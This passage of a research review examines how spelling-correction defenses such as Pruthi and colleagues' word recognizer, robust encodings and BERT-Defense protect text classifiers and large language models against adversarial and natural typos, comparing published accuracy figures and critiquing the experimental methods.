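For the word-only classifier, pass-through and neutral backoff have the same sensitivity, and both gave 63.2% accuracy against one edit. The background model is more sensitive and gave 59.6%, even though it made a third fewer errors. For the character-only classifier, accuracy rose as sensitivity fell, from 51.6% with pass-through to 53.6% with the background model and 55.2% with neutral backoff. The three methods ranked in the same order for BERT.

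Pruthi and colleagues conclude from such comparisons that sensitivity generally matters more than error rate, as long as error rates are reasonably low. The evidence is thin, because they plot robustness against the two measures for only three backoffs and two classifiers. That gives six points, all from variants of one recognizer on one set of reviews.

The word-plus-character classifier, which Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton left out of their plots, does not fit the explanation. For this classifier, the background model has half the sensitivity of pass-through and a lower error rate, so it should protect better. But accuracy against one edit was 59.4% with the background model and 61.5% with pass-through, and against two edits it was 49.8% and 56.5%. One possible reason is that a wrong real word, such as "luxurious" for "lugubrious", misleads this classifier more than an unrecognizable string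 does. Sensitivity would not capture this difference, because it counts each as one variant.

Chance may also explain some of these differences. Against all kinds of edit, BERT's scores with the spell checker and the three backoffs are all whole or half percentages, as they would be if the sample were 200 reviews. The code page of Pruthi and colleagues describes an option for testing on that number. In a sample of that size, the gap between 75.0% with neutral backoff and 73.0% with the background model is four reviews. The gap between either score and undefended BERT's is far too large to be due to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the recognizer helped against this attack, but much weaker evidence about which backoff is best or why.

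### Paraphrase detection

Pruthi and colleagues also tried the defense on 200 sentence pairs from the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC). The classifier, again BERT, had to decide whether the two sentences in each pair meant the same thing. The researchers retrained the recognizer on text from this corpus but did not train a background model, since the other two backoffs already worked well. The attacker could use all four kinds of edit.

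| Defense | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 60.0 | 31.0 |
| After the Deadline | 89.9 | 75.8 | 61.6 |
| Pass-through | 89.0 | 84.5 | 81.5 |
| Neutral | 84.0 | 82.5 | 82.5 |

The recognizer was more effective here than on film reviews. With pass-through, two edits lowered BERT's accuracy by only 7.5 points, compared with 58 points without a defense.

On the sentence-pair task, neutral backoff, the best choice for sentiment, did worse than pass-through on clean text and against one edit. It led by one point against two edits, a difference of two sentence pairs. The five points it lost on clean text came from correctly spelled names that the recognizer did not know and replaced with "a". A film review usually keeps its sentiment when an actor's name disappears. But if one sentence reports that Kowalski bought a company and the other that Novak bought it,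 replacing both names with "a" removes the only difference between them. The best backoff therefore depends on whether the task needs rare words, so one recognizer may not suit every classifier.

### A stronger corrector and natural typos

Pruthi returned to the problem with Sai Muralidhar Jayanthi and Graham Neubig in *NeuSpell* (2020), which presents an open-source toolkit of ten English spelling correctors. They repeated the sentiment attacks with a stronger corrector in front of the BiLSTM classifiers. The new corrector improved on the 2019 recognizer only slightly, and not in every setting. The comparison used the 2019 figures for pass-through rather than for neutral backoff, which replaces unknown words with "a" and had mostly protected better. It also did not include BERT as a classifier. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a better corrector would outperform neutral backoff.

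The 2019 recognizer was trained and tested on random edits, but people do not misspell at random. Many write "definately", which none of the four edits can produce from "definitely" because "a" and "i" are far apart on the keyboard. For their toolkit, Jayanthi and colleagues studied lists of real misspellings, modeled how people make them, and used the model to add realistic errors to training sentences. Training on these sentences instead of random edits raised the correction rate on natural typos, the share of misspelled words fixed, by nine percentage points. The recognizer's error rates on ordinary users' text may therefore be higher than those reported in 2019.

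*A Methodology for Generative Spelling Correction via Natural Spelling Errors Emulation* (2023) later compared the toolkit's correctors with the March 2023 version of GPT-4. On BEA60K, a large English collection of natural errors, GPT-4 and the toolkit's semi-character model, a close relative of the 2019 recognizer, each corrected 77% of the misspelled words. On F1, which also penalizes unnecessary changes, GPT-4 scored 76.0 and the semi-character model 68.6. On the smaller JFLEG collection, the toolkit's best corrector scored 83.3 and GPT-4 82.8. These GPT-4 scores are for text without punctuation. With punctuation, its F1 score on BEA60K fell to 69.1, close to that of the much smaller semi-character model.

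## How the defense fared in later tests

The 2019 experiments allowed one or two typos per text, drawn from the four kinds the recognizer had been trained on. Later researchers relaxed those limits in different ways, and each time the recognizer gave much less protection.

### A typo in every word

Jones and colleagues let the attacker put one typo in every word, including short words and stopwords. The first and last letters still had to stay in place, but a replacement letter no longer had to come from a neighboring key. Under these rules, the sentence "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 possible versions. Film reviews have about $10^{97}$ versions on average, compared with five million when the attacker can change only two words.

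They ran the attack on six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, and trained a recognizer with neutral backoff for each task. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| System | Clean text | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2 | 6.6 |
| BERT trained on random typos as well | 83.1 | 12.2 |
| Recognizer and BERT | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| Robust encodings and BERT | 76.1 | 71.3 |

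The recognizer was still far better than no defense, but the attack cut its accuracy by more than half. The 35.3% figure also overstates its robustness. A review can have $10^{97}$ versions, too many to search, so the attack tried only a handful of typos per word, and a fuller search would have found more errors. The 71.3% for robust encodings, the defense that Jones and colleagues proposed, is a guaranteed minimum accuracy across every permitted combination of typos.

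Jones and colleagues' robust encodings group easily confused words into clusters instead of trying to recover the intended word. The string "aut", for example, could be "at" with an extra letter or "aunt" with one missing, and there is no way to tell which from the letters alone. The encoding replaces every word in a cluster, along with its typos, with the cluster's most common word. BERT then trains on text converted in the same way, so it learns to work without distinguishing between words in the same cluster.

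The simplest way to build the clusters is to link any two words that share a possible typo and to merge all words that a chain of links connects. No typo can then move a vocabulary word out of its cluster. But the chains also merge words that nobody would confuse, such as "at" and "about", which share no typo with each other but are both linked to "abet". The better-performing version therefore balances two scores, stability and fidelity:

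$$\mathrm{Stab} = -\sum_i \rho_i\,|B_i| \qquad \mathrm{Fid} = -\sum_i \rho_i\,\lVert v_i - \mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the frequency of word $i$, and $|B_i|$ is the number of different encodings that its typos can produce. The vector $v_i$ has a 1 in the slot for word $i$ and 0 everywhere else, and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the average of the vectors in the word's cluster, weighted by frequency. The program starts with every word in its own cluster, repeatedly makes the merger that most improves a weighted sum of the two scores, and stops when no merger would improve it.

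Stability is close to sensitivity, since both count the different inputs an attacker can create. Fidelity plays a similar role to word error rate but is more forgiving. Under its formula, merging two words with frequencies $p$ and $q$ lowers fidelity by $2pq/(p+q)$. If each word makes up 1% of running text, the loss is 0.01. If the second is a thousand times rarer than the first, the loss is about 0.00002. Encoding "aunt" as "at" would count as an error for a spelling corrector every time, but it hardly lowers fidelity because "aunt" is much rarer than "at".

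For 66% of the film reviews, every permitted combination of typos leads to the same encoding, so the attacker's choice of typos makes no difference. Most other texts have few enough encodings for a computer to try them all, which is how Jones and colleagues obtained their guarantee. They could not check the recognizer this way, because its output for one word may depend on the typos in the words around it.

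Robust encodings lower accuracy on clean text by ten points on average, and by more on some tasks. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 84.6% to 69.1%. By the table's averages, plain BERT makes the fewest errors overall unless attackers write more than about 14% of the text. Above that share, robust encodings do best, so the recognizer is never the most accurate choice against this attack.

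Jones and colleagues also compared their result on film reviews, 80.7% with every word open to attack, with the 75.0% that Pruthi and colleagues had reported for a single typo. The two figures come from differently trained copies of BERT, and the 2020 copy scored 93.8% on clean reviews while the 2019 copy scored 90.3%. That difference may explain much of the 5.7-point gap. A fairer comparison comes from within the 2020 experiment, where the recognizer scored 53.2% on the same reviews under the weaker search.

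### Lookalike letters, phonetic spellings and missing spaces

Besides using typos, people who want to evade a filter can swap in characters that look alike, spell words by sound or run them together. Steffen Eger and Yannik Benz collected ten disguises of this kind in a 2020 benchmark called Zéroe. In *BERT-Defense* (2021), Keller, Mackensen and Eger applied them to 400 sentences and used several correctors to try to restore the originals. The scores below are MoverScores, which measure how close the restored sentence is in meaning to the original. Higher scores are better.

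| Disguise | Example | Recognizer | Spell checker | BERT-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner letters shuffled | A man is drnviig a car | 0.520 | 0.440 | 0.539 |
| Keyboard typos | A mwn is dricing a caf | 0.416 | 0.596 | 0.832 |
| Spaces missing | Aman isdriving a car | 0.400 | 0.459 | 0.820 |
| Phonetic spelling | Ae man izz dreyvinn a cahar | 0.302 | 0.397 | 0.569 |
| Lookalike characters | accented or foreign letters | 0.257 | 0.387 | 0.696 |

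The recognizer scored below a simple spell checker on eight of Zéroe's ten attacks. Its design explains some of this. It outputs one word for each word it receives, so it cannot split "isdriving" in two, and its vectors represent only 66 characters, which excludes most lookalikes. The keyboard result is more surprising because the recognizer trains on keyboard typos, but Zéroe also changes last letters, as in "caf" for "car", and the recognizer relies on those being correct. If Keller and colleagues used the released model, it had also learned its vocabulary from film reviews, while the test sentences came from other sources.

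Their own corrector, BERT-Defense, does not train on typos at all. For a typed word $\tilde{w}$ in context $c$, it scores each candidate $w$ by multiplying two probabilities:

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, c) \propto P(w \mid \tilde{w})\,P(w \mid c)$$

The program uses two scores for each candidate word. The first falls as more edits separate the candidate from the typed string. The second comes from BERT, which predicts the word from its context alone. The program goes through the sentence repeatedly, so that a better guess for one word improves the context for the next. A GPT model chooses between different ways of dividing the text into words. A version that was given information about the disguises, such as counting lookalike characters as small changes, did about as well as 27 paid crowd workers.

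BERT-Defense took about eight seconds per sentence, while the recognizer took a tenth of a second. Its errors were also more misleading. Given a garbled news sentence that originally began "china gives us regulators access", BERT-Defense produced "haine gave us regulators space to turn us over". The recognizer left most of the garbled words unchanged.

Keller and colleagues tested these correctors without a classifier, which can often label a badly restored sentence correctly. They also did not choose the edits to fool a particular model. Their scores therefore show that the recognizer does not generalize to new kinds of edit, but they do not measure its accuracy under attack.

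### Without the rules on first and last letters

In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Elias Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested the recognizer and robust encodings with and without five rules limiting the attacker. The rules, listed in the table below, are similar to those in the 2019 paper. BERT again classified film reviews, and the attacker could make up to ten changes.

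Attacks that followed the rules succeeded 70% of the time against the recognizer, compared with 97% against BERT alone. Without the rules, attacks on the recognizer succeeded 100% of the time, and successful attacks changed only 1.3 characters on average. The next table shows the success rate in percent when the attacker may break one rule but must follow the others.

| Rule dropped | Recognizer | Robust encodings |
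|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 | 1.0 |
| Lowercase English letters only | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| First character fixed | 98.6 | 88.9 |
| Last character fixed | 93.9 | 71.7 |
| No words under four characters | 74.6 | 1.0 |
| No word edited twice | 74.1 | 5.5 |

The attacker's 70% success rate is much higher than the 2019 results would suggest, mainly because the attacker was allowed more edits. The 2019 scores imply a success rate of about 23% with neutral backoff and at most two edits. The guarantee for robust encodings held almost perfectly when the attacker kept to the rules it assumed, but it gave almost no protection once the attacker could use a space, a digit or a punctuation mark.

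Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that such defenses give a false sense of robustness. The rules exist because changes to the ends of a word hinder reading more than changes inside it. The researchers reply that this protects the meaning of each word, but an attacker on a sentence classifier can obscure one word if readers still understand the rest.

The strength of this objection depends on the rule. It is strong for spaces and punctuation, because "beau tiful" is readable and a spammer has no reason to avoid it. First letters are a harder case. Swapping the first two letters slows readers down but does not stop them. Replacing the first letter, however, can turn "a dull film" into "a full film", and a classifier that then changes its answer has not clearly made a mistake. Abad Rocamora and colleagues checked meaning with an automatic similarity score, which was slightly higher without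 the rules (0.90 against 0.85) because the attacks needed fewer edits. But such a score is a poor guide to whether changing one letter has removed the sentiment. Some of the texts behind the 100% figure may therefore have changed in meaning, though probably too few for the defense to count as effective.

They consider adversarial training more promising than correction. When they trained BERT on attacks generated throughout training, the success rate of a single-character attack fell from 64% to 20%, but accuracy on clean reviews also fell, from 92.4% to 87.2%. The contrast with 2019, when adversarial training barely helped, suggests that Pruthi and colleagues had not tested the method fairly.

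### Large language models

Large language models are trained on a great deal of misspelled text, so they may be able to recognize misspelled words without a separate recognizer. Bhuwan Dhingra, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, studied this question with Luke Moffett in *Close or Cloze?* (Moffett and Dhingra, 2025). They built a dataset called Ad-Word by disguising 7,911 words in nine ways, which produced about 326,000 strings. The disguises fall into typos, phonetic spellings and visual lookalikes. A model receives one disguised word with no sentence around it and has to name the original.

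Five people got 64.1% right on the task. GPT-4 scored 8.7 points higher with fifty solved examples in its prompt. Open models, except the smallest Falcon, came fairly close to the human score on typos but not on lookalikes. Without examples, the best open model on lookalikes, Falcon-40B, scored 21 points below people, and Llama 2 70B scored 23 points below. All the models tested date from 2023, so the gap is weak evidence about current open models. The human score isn't an upper limit either, since some of the errors may have been typing mistakes.

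Moffett and Dhingra put disguised words back into the abstracts of scientific papers and asked three smaller open models to recover them. With this context, each model recovered only 35% to 53% of the words it had missed in isolation.

They also tried a defense much like the 2019 one, with a small corrector in front of a larger model. The larger model, Mistral-7B, had to detect hateful, offensive or toxic comments. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen offending comment a higher score than a harmless one. Disguising half the words with lookalikes lowered the AUC from 0.80 to 0.65. The corrector, a version of ByT5, which reads text as individual bytes instead of word fragments, raised it to 0.77.

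ByT5 recovered 80% of the loss, but under favorable conditions. It had trained on the same kinds of lookalikes that it then had to undo. A version trained only on typos and phonetic spellings recovered lookalikes 41 percentage points less often than people did. Moffett and Dhingra also ran the corrector only on words containing characters outside the basic English set. This restriction kept the corrector from damaging ordinary words, but an attacker could get around it with plain typos.

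Most work on newer models uses random typos. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models in 12 languages with errors that imitate real typing on each language's keyboard. With typos in 10% of words, the smallest instruction-tuned Gemma model's average score fell by 9.9% and the largest's by 3.7%. Larger models were not consistently more robust, as the smallest and largest Qwen models each lost 5.7%. Scores held fairly steady on judging whether one sentence follows from another but fell more on mathematical reasoning. Gemma models lost nothing on average in English but 11.9% in Russian.

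Realistic typos also did less harm than random ones. When Zhao and colleagues put typos in 40% of the words in a set of math problems, one Gemma model scored 42.7% with typos that imitated human typing and 26.0% with edits that ignored the keyboard layout. They suggest that human typos were already in the models' training data. If so, random edits overstate the harm from ordinary typing mistakes. They still understate the harm from an attacker who can search for damaging edits. Against Llama 2-Chat, a 2023 model with seven billion parameters, Abad Rocamora and colleagues reached a success rate of 95% on film reviews with about two and a half character changes each.

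Misspellings still affect the newest models. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues altered 10% of the words in four reasoning benchmarks in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026). Keyboard typos lowered the average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 90.8% to 81.5%. With extended reasoning switched on, the drop was larger, from 90.5% to 75.8%.

Part of that loss arises because Zhu and colleagues let typos fall on numbers, which is a questionable choice. Changing 15 to 51 in a math problem makes it a different problem, and no reader could solve it as intended. Zhao and colleagues had left numbers alone for this reason. When Zhu and colleagues analyzed four open models on math problems, a swap in a number turned a right answer wrong 77% of the time, compared with 33% for other swaps. The 33% is still high, so typos in numbers do not explain the whole loss.

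*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found smaller losses on multiple-choice questions. Typos alone lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by about 2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The most damaging word-level change on each benchmark, which could also be a deleted stopword or a split word, lowered its score by 6.5 points on average and that of GPT-5 by 9.3, though GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Having Opus 4.5 reason step by step reduced its average loss only from 2.8 points to 2.4. Reasoning made things worse in the GPT-5.4 result, but the models and tasks differ too much to say why the two results disagree.

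Pruthi and colleagues proposed correcting the text first, and whether this helps seems to depend on the kind of text. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) misspelled or reworded the instruction that tells a model what to do, but left the text to be classified unchanged. Asking the model to repair the instruction before following it removed 42% of the accuracy loss on average, and a version trained for the purpose removed 59%. The best alternative removed 34%. For misspellings alone, simple self-correction cut the loss from 7.7% of the model's accuracy to 1.6%. However, the models were small (Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large), and an instruction such as "classify the sentiment of this text" is especially easy to repair because it is short and made of common words.

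Zhu and colleagues had much less success with whole questions and passages. When Llama 3.1 8B repaired its own input, its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about a passage fell from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote content that the questions depended on. An ordinary spell checker helped slightly with keyboard typos and hurt slightly with swaps, but these differences were only one to four questions out of 100 in each test. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, repaired the passages with keyboard typos well and made no difference in the other three tests.

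Zhu and colleagues also built a corrector that looks for words that break into unusual fragments and replaces them with similar dictionary words. It was good at finding damaged words but restored the right one only about 70% of the time, and it did not improve accuracy overall. They argue that a wrong but fluent word does more harm than the typo, because the typo is at least recognizable as an error.
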